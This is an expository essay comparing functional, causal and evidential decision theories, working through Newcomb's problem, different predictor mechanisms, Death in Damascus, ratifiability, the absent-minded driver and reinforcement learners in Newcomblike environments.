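In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as one of FDT's main challenges, alongside its counterintuitive results. A forum post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, sketches a version of FDT that ignores counterpossibles and does not try to define in the abstract when two algorithms are the same. In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT's defenders can stipulate that the forecast or the twin's choice changes with the function's output. The missing theory matters more in problems where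 it is unclear what depends on the function.

### One diagram for all three theories

The graphs for CDT and FDT contain different variables, which makes the theories hard to compare. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents both theories on the same graph. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism node for each ordinary variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as the agent's policy in a problem with only one decision.

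Newcomb's problem then looks like this (the payoff's own mechanism plays no part, so the diagram omits it):

```
decision rule ───> forecasting mechanism ───> forecast
      │                                          │
      v                                          v
     act ─────────────────────────────────────> payoff
```

The arrow from the decision rule to the forecasting mechanism means that the predictor responds to how the agent decides. It replaces the vaguer "predisposition" in CDT's graph. Each theory starts from a different place or follows the arrows differently:

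- Under EDT, the agent conditions on the act. The act is evidence about the decision rule, which is evidence about the forecast, so information travels backwards along one arrow and then forwards along the others.
- Under CDT, the agent intervenes on the act. This removes the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act gives no information about the forecast, and only the bottom arrow matters.
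- Under FDT, the agent intervenes on the decision rule. The change reaches the payoff by both routes, through the act and through the forecast.

Game theorists use similar graphs. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), an arrow from a mechanism to a player's decision rule means that the player's best rule depends on that mechanism.

The diagram also shows that FDT differs from CDT in two ways. A functional agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and it uses a different idea of what an intervention on the rule would change. An agent could adopt the first difference without the second. MacDermott and colleagues call the resulting theory updateless CDT. ("Updateless" means that the agent evaluates its rule without first taking account of what it has observed, which makes no difference here because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing.)

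In Newcomb's problem, an updateless causal agent takes one box because its decision rule causally influences the forecast. But it defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues imagine twins with identical source code, which a computer compiles separately into each twin's decision rule. A physical intervention on one twin's rule changes the result of one compilation but not the other. FDT's intervention changes what the code compiles to in every case, so it changes both twins' rules.

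| | What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | it learns what it does | one box | cooperate |
| CDT | its act changes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | its own decision rule changes | one box | defect |
| FDT | the rule changes wherever the same code runs | one box | cooperate |

An agent that evaluates decision rules can therefore have a reason to take one box without supposing anything impossible, as long as the predictor responds to those rules. A causal decision theorist will object, as with the choice of a program in the machine game, that an agent already facing the boxes is too late to influence the prediction by choosing a rule. The twin prisoner's dilemma is a harder test because the agent cannot physically influence its twin, even by changing its decision rule.

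MacDermott and colleagues also compare what an agent would need to learn to use each theory. An agent using EDT could watch similar agents face the same problem and record their acts and payoffs. An agent using CDT would need an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign decision rules instead of acts. Nobody has described an experiment for FDT. Such an experiment would have to show what happens when the same code compiles differently everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no such method exists for subjunctive dependence.

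MacDermott and colleagues suggest conditioning on the decision rule as a substitute. An agent would then need only observations of how agents with different rules fare, and it would still take one box and cooperate with its twin. They expect this theory to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

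## Whether the answer depends on how the predictor works

Newcomb's problem specifies how often the predictor is right, but not how it makes its predictions. It might use statistics about people who resemble the agent, know about a gene that affects how people choose, scan the agent's brain for a decision, or simulate the whole person. The payoff table could be the same in all these cases, but some philosophers think the right choice would differ.

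### Forecasts from statistics

Neal describes a predictor without special powers. It sorts people into categories by facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how large their brains are, and it finds out how often people in each category take one box. In one example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that always forecast the more common act in each category would correctly predict 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. To make these rates equal, the predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group, well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

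People may not do with real money what they say they would do, so the predictor has to collect its statistics by putting a sample of people in front of real boxes. This takes some deceit, because it has to convince them that its forecasts already have a certain accuracy. If their choices are less predictable than that, it tries again with new people and a lower accuracy, until it can achieve what it claims.

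Neal's percentages are invented, and the only real data he discusses come from a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, though no such program existed. With only about a dollar at stake, 65% of the people took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. As Neal points out, this figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

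The agent must also believe that the accuracy figure applies to its own choice. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only what she studies, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out that the closed box is probably empty before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence, and EDT and CDT both recommend two boxes. Neal avoids this by using categories that people can't place themselves in, such as brain volume or gene variants. An agent that doesn't know its category can treat its own act as evidence about it. In the example, 15% of people take one box (4% from the larger category and 11% from the smaller), so the probability that the closed box is full, given that the agent takes only that box, is

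(0.139 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.11) / 0.15 ≈ 0.77.

An evidential agent therefore takes one box, while a causal agent takes both. Someone with enough money and a willingness to ignore ethical objections could set up this situation today.

### The impersonal problem

Neal argues that the causal agent is right, using a simpler case he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. Here the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every closed box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves every closed box empty if most would take both.

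Suppose the agent knows that the proportion who would take one box is either 80% or 20%, considers these equally likely, and regards itself as typical. If it takes one box, the probability that the proportion is 80% becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Likewise, if the agent takes both boxes, it becomes 80% confident that the closed box is empty. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has one of $201,000, so an evidential agent takes one. A causal agent takes both because its choice doesn't affect what the majority would do.

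People who favour one box often ask those who favour two why they aren't rich, since in the standard problem most people who take one box leave with $1 million. This argument fails within any one population in the impersonal problem, because everyone in it finds the same thing in the closed box, and so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. An evidential decision theorist could reply that populations in which most people take one box are richer, and that the agent doesn't know which kind of population it is in. Neal makes a similar comparison between groups in the prisoner's dilemma, and answers that the agent has no control over which group it is in. This is true, but an evidential decision theorist does not accept that control is what matters.

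Neal compares voting in a large election to the impersonal problem, and gives an example in which EDT looks less attractive. In it, a voter supports the liberal candidate. She is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She regards her decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not as evidence about anyone else. Since most conscientious people support the other candidate, EDT gives her a reason to stay home. CDT may also recommend staying home, but only because voting takes time and one vote is very unlikely to matter.

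To get back to the standard problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they read. The predictor might use church records, library loans or bowling scores. The agent has little idea which the predictor uses or how any of them relates to taking one box. Neal argues that an agent who knew all the causal connections would take both boxes whatever those connections were, so an agent who doesn't know them should too.

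The philosopher John Pollock had made a similar argument about a single gene. An agent who had taken a genetic test would take both boxes whatever the result, so it should also take both without the test. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem, because the agent's act is evidence about what is in the box only if the agent hasn't taken the test. Assuming that this difference doesn't matter means assuming that EDT is wrong. The same reply applies to Neal's argument about the town. His examples make the causal view more appealing, but they don't refute someone who thinks that evidence is what counts.

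### An agent that notices its own inclinations

Eells's tickle defence for the smoking lesion also applies to Newcomb's problem if a common cause, such as a gene, influences the forecast and also influences the choice through inclinations the agent can notice. Suppose half of people feel inclined to take one box and half to take two, 90% of each group act on their inclination, and the predictor detects the inclination correctly 90% of the time. The forecast is then right 82% of the time about each act (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an evidential agent that doesn't know its own inclination takes one box.

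But if the agent notices that it is inclined to take one box, the probability that the closed box is full is 0.9 whichever act it chooses:

P(full | one box & inclination) = P(full | two boxes & inclination) = 0.9

Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more under EDT as well. An agent that notices the opposite inclination replaces 0.9 with 0.1 and reaches the same conclusion. The defence is named after the felt inclination and is meant to show that a self-aware evidential agent chooses as a causal agent would.

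The defence fails if the common cause affects the choice in a way the agent cannot notice beforehand. Ahmed discusses two prisoners who share a mechanism of deliberation. Even if each prisoner knows all their inclinations so far, they learn which choice the mechanism produces only by deciding, so their decision is still evidence about the other prisoner's choice.

Neal describes a case in which the smoking lesion affects people's decision rules. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts, but people with the lesion tend to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Eells had ruled this out because he assumed that all rational people use the correct rule, whether or not they have the lesion. Neal replies that, whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, the long dispute shows that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades. If everyone were perfectly rational,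 they would also all make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill.

The tickle defence shows that EDT recommends taking both boxes in some cases that resemble Newcomb's problem. But in those cases the predictor's general accuracy no longer applies to an agent that knows its own inclination, so Neal doesn't count them as Newcomb problems.

### When the predictor reads a decision

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box, though he had defended taking two since 1976. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers someone $10,000 to intend, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. By noon the person no longer has any reason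 to drink, and someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

Graphs of decision problems usually include the act but not the decision that leads to it. Spohn adds a node for the decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that result in an intention. If someone really makes up their mind before midnight, their decision situation causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The money outweighs the sickness, so the rational decision is to drink.

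Spohn applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem and contrasts his graph with one based on Eells:

```
Eells:   unknown cause ───> decision situation ───> act
               │
               └──────────> forecast

Spohn:   decision situation ───> act
               │
               └──────────> forecast
```

In Eells's graph, an agent that knows its decision situation learns nothing more about the forecast from its act, so it takes both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision situation influences the forecast. Deciding to take one box therefore makes a favourable forecast more likely, so CDT recommends it. All the arrows run forwards in time. Spohn still thinks that someone should smoke if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. But if the desire itself caused cancer, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and would not smoke.

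An early decision is harder to justify in Newcomb's problem than in the toxin puzzle, where the scientist explicitly asks for one. Newcomb's agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that such an agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

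Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. His version of Newcomb's problem requires that the agent have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and a decision first made then cannot have caused the forecast. Spohn's definition of being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so his argument may work for an agent who had already decided when the predictor examined it. It gives an agent who is still undecided at the boxes no causal reason to take only one. Updateless CDT takes one box for a reason similar to Spohn's, but in its case the forecast responds to the agent's decision rule.

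### When the predictor simulates the agent

Statistical forecasts can be fairly good, but Neal doubts that they could ever be right 99.99% of the time. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that to predict such a person, the predictor would have to measure the brain in great detail and simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings before the real person starts to deliberate. Nobody can do this now. Quantum physics also rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, although an approximate copy might be good enough.

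Neal assumes functionalism about consciousness, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed simulation is conscious, and its thoughts seem just like the real person's. An agent deliberating about the boxes therefore can't tell which of the two it is. If it is the real person, taking one box costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real closed box. With an equal chance of each, the difference in value under CDT is

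U(one box) − U(two boxes) = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

Taking both boxes no longer dominates, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. Neal notes that Lewis, who had suggested predicting people with replicas, did not consider that he might be the replica.

Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer with both kinds of predictor, recommending two boxes if the forecasts are statistical and one box if they come from a simulation. Taking both boxes at 60% accuracy but one box at 99% could also be justified if the predictor uses a different mechanism at each accuracy.

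Neal's argument relies on several premises, including that the simulation is conscious. If functionalism is false and the simulation is not conscious, a conscious agent can be sure that it is the real person. Neal would then treat the forecast like a statistical one and take both boxes. But the agent doesn't need to be confident that functionalism is true, because CDT recommends one box whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. An agent that thinks functionalism has a 1% chance of being true might put the probability of being the simulation at half a percent, and it would still expect about $4,000 more from taking one box than from taking both.

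CDT recommends one box only if the simulation also cares what happens to the real person. If it doesn't, its choice affects nothing it values, so the agent should choose as if it were the real person, and CDT recommends two boxes. Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation thinks almost exactly like the real person and never knows that it isn't that person. If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, the simulation only has to value the real person's money more than a thousandth as much as its own.

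The claim that near-perfect forecasts require a conscious simulation is less secure. A questionnaire might predict people with very firm opinions almost perfectly. Those people would probably know their own opinions, though, and the tickle defence would then apply to them. A model might also leave out most of a person's experience and still predict the choice correctly. An agent with a full range of experiences would then know that it wasn't the model.

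### Whether functional decision theory's answer jumps

According to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, many functional decision theorists also argue that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. This argument works for CDT too, so it doesn't favor FDT, and FDT doesn't need it. An FDT agent takes one box even if it is certain that it is the real person and that the simulation feels nothing, because the two share a decision function.

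The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most predictors would not run the agent's algorithm or anything like it. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is a mere statistical correlation, like the one between smoking and the lesion, so a functional agent takes both boxes. The theories' recommendations then depend on the mechanism as follows:

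| How the predictor makes its forecast | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about similar people | one box | two boxes | two boxes, on MacAskill's reading |
| A common cause that the agent can notice | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |
| A common cause that the agent can't notice | one box | two boxes | two boxes, if the cause doesn't involve the agent's function |
| Reading a decision the agent has already made | one box, unless the agent already knows its decision | two boxes, or one on Spohn's account | one box, if the decision is the output of the agent's function |
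| Simulating the agent | one box | two boxes, or one if the agent may be the simulation | one box |

MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that functional decision theorists could accept taking both boxes when the prediction is statistical. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. But Neal's scenarios give at least some reason to think that how the predictor works does matter.

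MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation changes too abruptly. Suppose a physical process makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the closed box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose a person observes the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. The FDT agent presumably takes one box, although the only change is that the influence now passes through someone making a prediction. There are many cases in between, such as one where the predictor barely understands what they are doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change to such a predictor could determine how many boxes it is rational to take.

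One reply is that CDT's recommendations can also depend on tiny physical changes. A causal agent takes one box if a wire lets its choice determine what goes into the closed box, but takes both if the wire is cut. Another reply is that subjunctive dependence can come in degrees, since Yudkowsky and Soares allow an imperfect model to depend more weakly on the agent's function. Let d be the amount by which changing the output from "two boxes" to "one box" raises the probability that the closed box is full. Taking one box is better if d × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. As d falls to one in a thousand, the advantage of taking one box shrinks gradually to zero, and below that the recommendation changes. The value no longer changes abruptly, but FDT has no agreed method for calculating d when the predictor's model of the agent is only partly accurate.

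MacAskill's last objection on this subject is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if people in that country use the sign to mean "positive", but different algorithms if they use it to mean "negative". The foreign calculator's hardware is the same either way, so whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm may depend on how someone interprets its output. It could also be too easy to interpret a system as running the agent's algorithm. If part of the US economy happened to match that algorithm, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changed along with its choice.

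In a reply below the essay, Demski says that FDT was partly meant to be vague, as a general term for several related theories. He thinks the problems behind the indeterminacy also affect other theories, and that EDT has serious trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own acts. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* presents a version of FDT that is meant to avoid the objection, but applying it still requires deciding whether a forecast depends on the agent's function. For a predictor that uses statistics, that is the point in dispute.

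Neal's argument for taking one box faces a similar difficulty. If it is a matter of interpretation which computation a system performs, a functionalist who identifies minds with computations may have to say that it is also a matter of interpretation whether the predictor's computer contains a second conscious agent.

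## When the environment responds to the agent's expected or randomised choice

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory doesn't need to predict its own choice, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever it expects to do. When the predictor tries to make the predicted choice the worse one, the option the agent prefers can change with what it expects to do.

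Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example, Death in Damascus, in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts people perfectly and has already written the city where he will look in his appointment book. The man dies if he and Death are in the same city. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, and fleeing costs $1,000.

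| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Neither act dominates. Let p be the man's probability that he will stay. Since Death's predictions are perfect, p is also the probability that Death will be in Damascus. CDT holds this probability fixed when it compares the acts:

U(stay) = (1 − p) × $1,000,000

U(flee) = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

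As the man becomes more confident that he will choose one act, the expected value of the other rises. If he is 90% confident that he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so he should flee. If he is 90% confident that he will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing is worth $99,000, so he should stay.

EDT and FDT both recommend staying, because the man dies either way and fleeing adds the $1,000 fare. If he stays, Death is in Damascus and he gets $0. If he flees, Death is in Aleppo and he gets −$1,000.

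### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey proposed a test for choices like these in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He separated the agent's final decision from the act that carries it out, so that an agent who has decided on one act can still ask how good another would be. A choice a is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it:

U(a | the agent has decided on a) ≥ U(b | the agent has decided on a) for every act b.

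In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not. The inequality has the same form as the equilibrium condition in the psychological version of the problem, and only taking both boxes meets that condition.

In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. A man who has decided to stay expects $0 from staying and $999,000 from fleeing, and a man who has decided to flee expects −$1,000 from fleeing and $1,000,000 from staying. If rational choices must be ratifiable, neither act is rational as it stands.

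### Deliberation to equilibrium

Brian Skyrms developed a model in which an agent treats its own calculations as evidence about what it will do. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) used it to explain what CDT recommends in unstable cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes how the process works:

1. The agent starts with a probability for each act and calculates the acts' expected utilities.
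2. It considers itself rational, so it raises its probability of doing the act that looks better, without becoming certain of it.
3. Its new probabilities are evidence about where Death will be, so it calculates the expected utilities again.
4. It stops when the calculation gives it no reason to change its probabilities.

Suppose the man adjusts p by a quarter of the difference between the two expected utilities, measured in millions of dollars. If he starts at 90%, p falls to 70%, then 60%, then 55%, with each step halving the distance to the point where he is indifferent. The adjustments have to be gradual, because if he used the whole difference, p would alternate between 90% and 10.1% for ever.

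He is indifferent when

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 = p × 1,000,000 − 1,000,

which gives 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. So in equilibrium, he thinks he is 50.05% likely to stay. The probability is slightly above a half because Death has to be slightly more likely to be in Damascus to make the cost of fleeing worthwhile.

This settles what the man should believe about his choice, but not what he should do. According to Joyce, he may choose either act, or decide by tossing a coin with any bias. Arntzenius thinks CDT doesn't determine which acts are rational here, only what the man should believe. *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that he tosses a mental coin with a 50.05% chance of "stay", partly because someone who often faced such cases and usually stayed would be wrong to keep putting the probability of staying near a half.

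The equilibrium can be far from a half in other problems. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if it is, and not pressing is worth 0. Suppose also that the agent's probability of being a psychopath always equals its probability of pressing, q. The agent is indifferent when 10(1 − q) − 90q = 0, so q is 10%. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that this is close to the right answer, although an agent that tosses a biased coin will sometimes press the button.

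### Coins that Death can and cannot foresee

The man's mental coin doesn't help him, because it is only pseudo-random. He can't predict how it will land, but Death knows enough about him to foresee it. He dies either way, and just under half the time he also pays $1,000 to die in Aleppo.

Ahmed's Random Coin case makes fleeing free and adds a stranger who offers the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the man will buy it but not how it will land. If he buys the coin and goes wherever it sends him, he has a 50% chance of survival. Otherwise he is certain to die.

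CDT still recommends against buying. If Death is in Damascus with probability d, and survival is worth $1,000,000 as before, the three options have these values:

- staying: (1 − d) × $1,000,000
- fleeing: d × $1,000,000
- buying the coin: $500,000 − $1 = $499,999

At least one of the first two values is $500,000 or more, whatever d is, so the coin looks like a waste of a dollar, even though the man knows that he will die without it. An evidential agent buys the coin because survival is much more likely given that it does. A functional agent buys the coin because Death's prediction of where the agent will go depends on the output of the agent's decision function.

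*Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that another version of CDT might recommend the coin, and offers a case that doesn't depend on how an agent deliberates. The man values survival at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk to the gods, which he values at $1,501.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
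|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than going to Aleppo in the first column, worse than staying in the second, and worse than both in the third. Whatever the probabilities of the columns, at least one of the other acts has a higher causal expected utility, so no causal agent climbs. But Death is always in the right place, so a man gets $500 if he climbs and $0 if he does anything else.

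A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the prediction was already fixed, so a man who meets Death on Olympus would have got $1,000 if he had been somewhere else.

### When Death knows only the odds

Death may instead know the man's policy without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose the man can randomise in a way that nobody can foresee. Death learns p, the probability of staying in the man's policy, and chooses his own city by a separate draw with the same odds. The man stays and Death goes to Aleppo with probability p(1 − p), and the man flees and Death goes to Damascus with the same probability. The expected value of the policy is therefore

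V(p) = 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000.

Multiplying this out gives V = −2,000,000p² + 2,001,000p − 1,000. The coefficient of p² is negative, so V has a single peak, where its slope, 2,001,000 − 4,000,000p, is zero. This happens at p = 0.50025.

| Probability of staying | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 |
| 50% | $499,500 |
| 50.025% (best policy) | $499,500.125 |
| 50.05% (equilibrium) | $499,500 |
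| 100% | $0 |

The best policy differs from the equilibrium because the man's policy also determines Death's odds. At 50.05%, he is indifferent between staying and fleeing if Death's odds are fixed. But he stays slightly more often than he flees, so he would benefit from lowering p, which makes Death slightly less likely to go to Damascus.

The equilibrium costs him only 12.5 cents here, but this loss grows with the cost of fleeing. If fleeing cost $500,000, he would stay with probability 75% in equilibrium, for an expected value of $250,000. The best policy would be to stay with probability 62.5%, for an expected value of $281,250.

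No table of pure acts (acts done for certain) contains this information. Staying for certain is worth $0 and fleeing for certain is worth −$1,000, whether or not Death foresees the draw. A fair toss between the two acts is worth −$500 if Death foresees the draw and $499,500 if he doesn't. Two problems can therefore have the same value for every pure act even though the value of a mixture differs by $500,000.

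The usual rule for mixtures also fails. In an ordinary table, a policy that randomises is worth the average of its rows, so it can't be worth more than the best row. Here nearly every policy that randomises is worth more than either pure act. The original table, with Death's location in the columns, gives the right sum in each cell, but it can't give the probability of each column, because that depends on the man's policy rather than on the act it produces. The man could add a row for every value of p, but he would need the formula for V to fill them in.

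### Dependence functions

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give a general model of such problems. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a dependant. A dependant can be a predictor, a twin or the agent itself. If the agent's policy is π₀, dependant j follows the policy

πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀),

where Fⱼ is a dependence function. It takes the agent's probabilities for its acts as input and returns the dependant's probabilities.

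The problem begins in some state, and each state belongs to one dependant. That dependant's policy produces an act by a random draw. The act and the current state then determine the probabilities of the next state. This repeats until the problem ends and the agent receives a payoff. Each draw is independent of the others.

If Death copies the man's odds, Death's dependence function is F(p) = p. In Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes one box and F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the closed box, so a predictor who is right 75% of the time has F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

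Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent using causal decision theory could arrive at the *ex ante* optimal policy by reasoning from inside the problem. This is the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent following it. Their approach extends the argument that the agent in Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation, and builds on earlier work on the absent-minded driver problem.

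### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem of the absent-minded driver in 1997. A driver on a motorway must take the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

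If he continues at each exit with probability c, he gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c². His policy is worth

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

This is another curve, with a peak at c = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always exiting. Death in Damascus has a similar formula because the man's policy operates twice, once in himself and once in Death, much as the driver's policy may operate at both exits.

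Suppose the driver can't randomise and sets out planning to continue. When he reaches an exit, he might think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off would then be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He seems to have a reason to abandon the best available plan, though he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

The conflict disappears if he randomises and assigns probabilities to being at each exit in proportion to how often he expects to reach it. With c = 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second 2/3 of the time, so his probabilities of being at each are 3/5 and 2/5. Turning off now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and follows his policy afterwards, he expects 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. He is indifferent between the two, so the policy is ratifiable.

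Cooper and colleagues call this way of assigning probabilities Generalised Thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that when every dependant is an exact copy of the agent, the best policy is always ratifiable for a causal agent who assigns probabilities this way.

### When a causal agent can justify the best policy

Death in Damascus fits this result if the man thinks he might be the process in Death's mind that makes the draw. He appears once as himself and once in Death's mind, so each has a probability of a half. The advantage of choosing "stay" over "flee" is then:

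- if he is the real man: 1,000,000(1 − 2p) + 1,000
- if he is in Death's mind, where his choice determines only where Death goes: 1,000,000(1 − 2p)

The sum of these is the slope of V. Their average is zero when p = 0.50025, so his equilibrium is now the best policy. The calculation that gave 50.05% included only the real man's half.

The main result of Cooper and colleagues extends this to dependants that aren't exact copies. It requires dependence functions that are differentiable, meaning that a small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional effect on each dependant's policy. The agent's probability of being a given dependant then depends partly on how strongly that dependant's policy responds to the agent's. With such beliefs, a policy π₀ is ratifiable for a causal agent exactly when

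∂E[u | π₀] / ∂π₀(a) ≤ 0 for every act a.

In words, no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the policy's expected utility. The best policy always meets this condition.

Other policies can meet it too, including terrible ones. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 2 if they both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

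F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: defecting for certain, cooperating with a probability of about 36%, and cooperating with a probability of about 88%. The last is the best, with an expected utility of about 2.2. Cooperating 36% of the time is the worst of all her policies, at about 1.7, but it is still ratifiable because the slope of the expected utility curve is zero at its minimum as well as at its maximum. The result therefore shows that a causal agent can justify the best policy, but not that the agent will choose it.

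It also depends on beliefs that a causal decision theorist may not share. Dorothea has to assign some probability to being part of whatever determines Theodora's choice, even if Theodora never simulates her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as it does. Someone who thinks that only a conscious simulation could be mistaken for the agent has no reason to agree. The standard of success is also evidential, because it uses the expected utility given the policy. If Newcomb's predictor relied on the agent's DNA, a causal agent choosing a policy at any time after its birth would still choose to take both boxes.

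The approach can fail if a dependence function is discontinuous, because in some such problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind make the best policy ratifiable. It also requires the draws to be independent once the policies are fixed, and the paper shows that this assumption can't be relaxed.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

An agent could also try to learn the best policy from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy. A value-based learner estimates the reward it can expect from each act in each situation, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. The usual theory assumes that rewards depend on the situation and the act.

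Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners whose rewards also depend directly on their policy. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the car might learn that careful driving is better. But if the car always drives carefully and people know this, they cut in front of it. (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a related kind of environment, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do.)

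In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking one box, and the open box contains 5. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking two earns 5. But under any given policy, taking two boxes pays 5 more on average than taking one, so the learner shifts towards taking two and its rewards fall.

Suppose a learner eventually almost always chooses an act with the highest estimated value, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Bell and colleagues prove that it can then settle only on a ratifiable policy, because under any other policy a different act would be better and the learner would eventually discover this. In Death in Damascus with a $1,000 cost of fleeing, such a learner could settle only on a 50.05% chance of staying, although the best policy is a 50.025% chance.

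The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every act. If it stops trying some of them, its policy only has to satisfy the weaker condition that all the acts it still takes are equally good. A policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so a learner that stops taking two boxes early enough can end up always taking one box.

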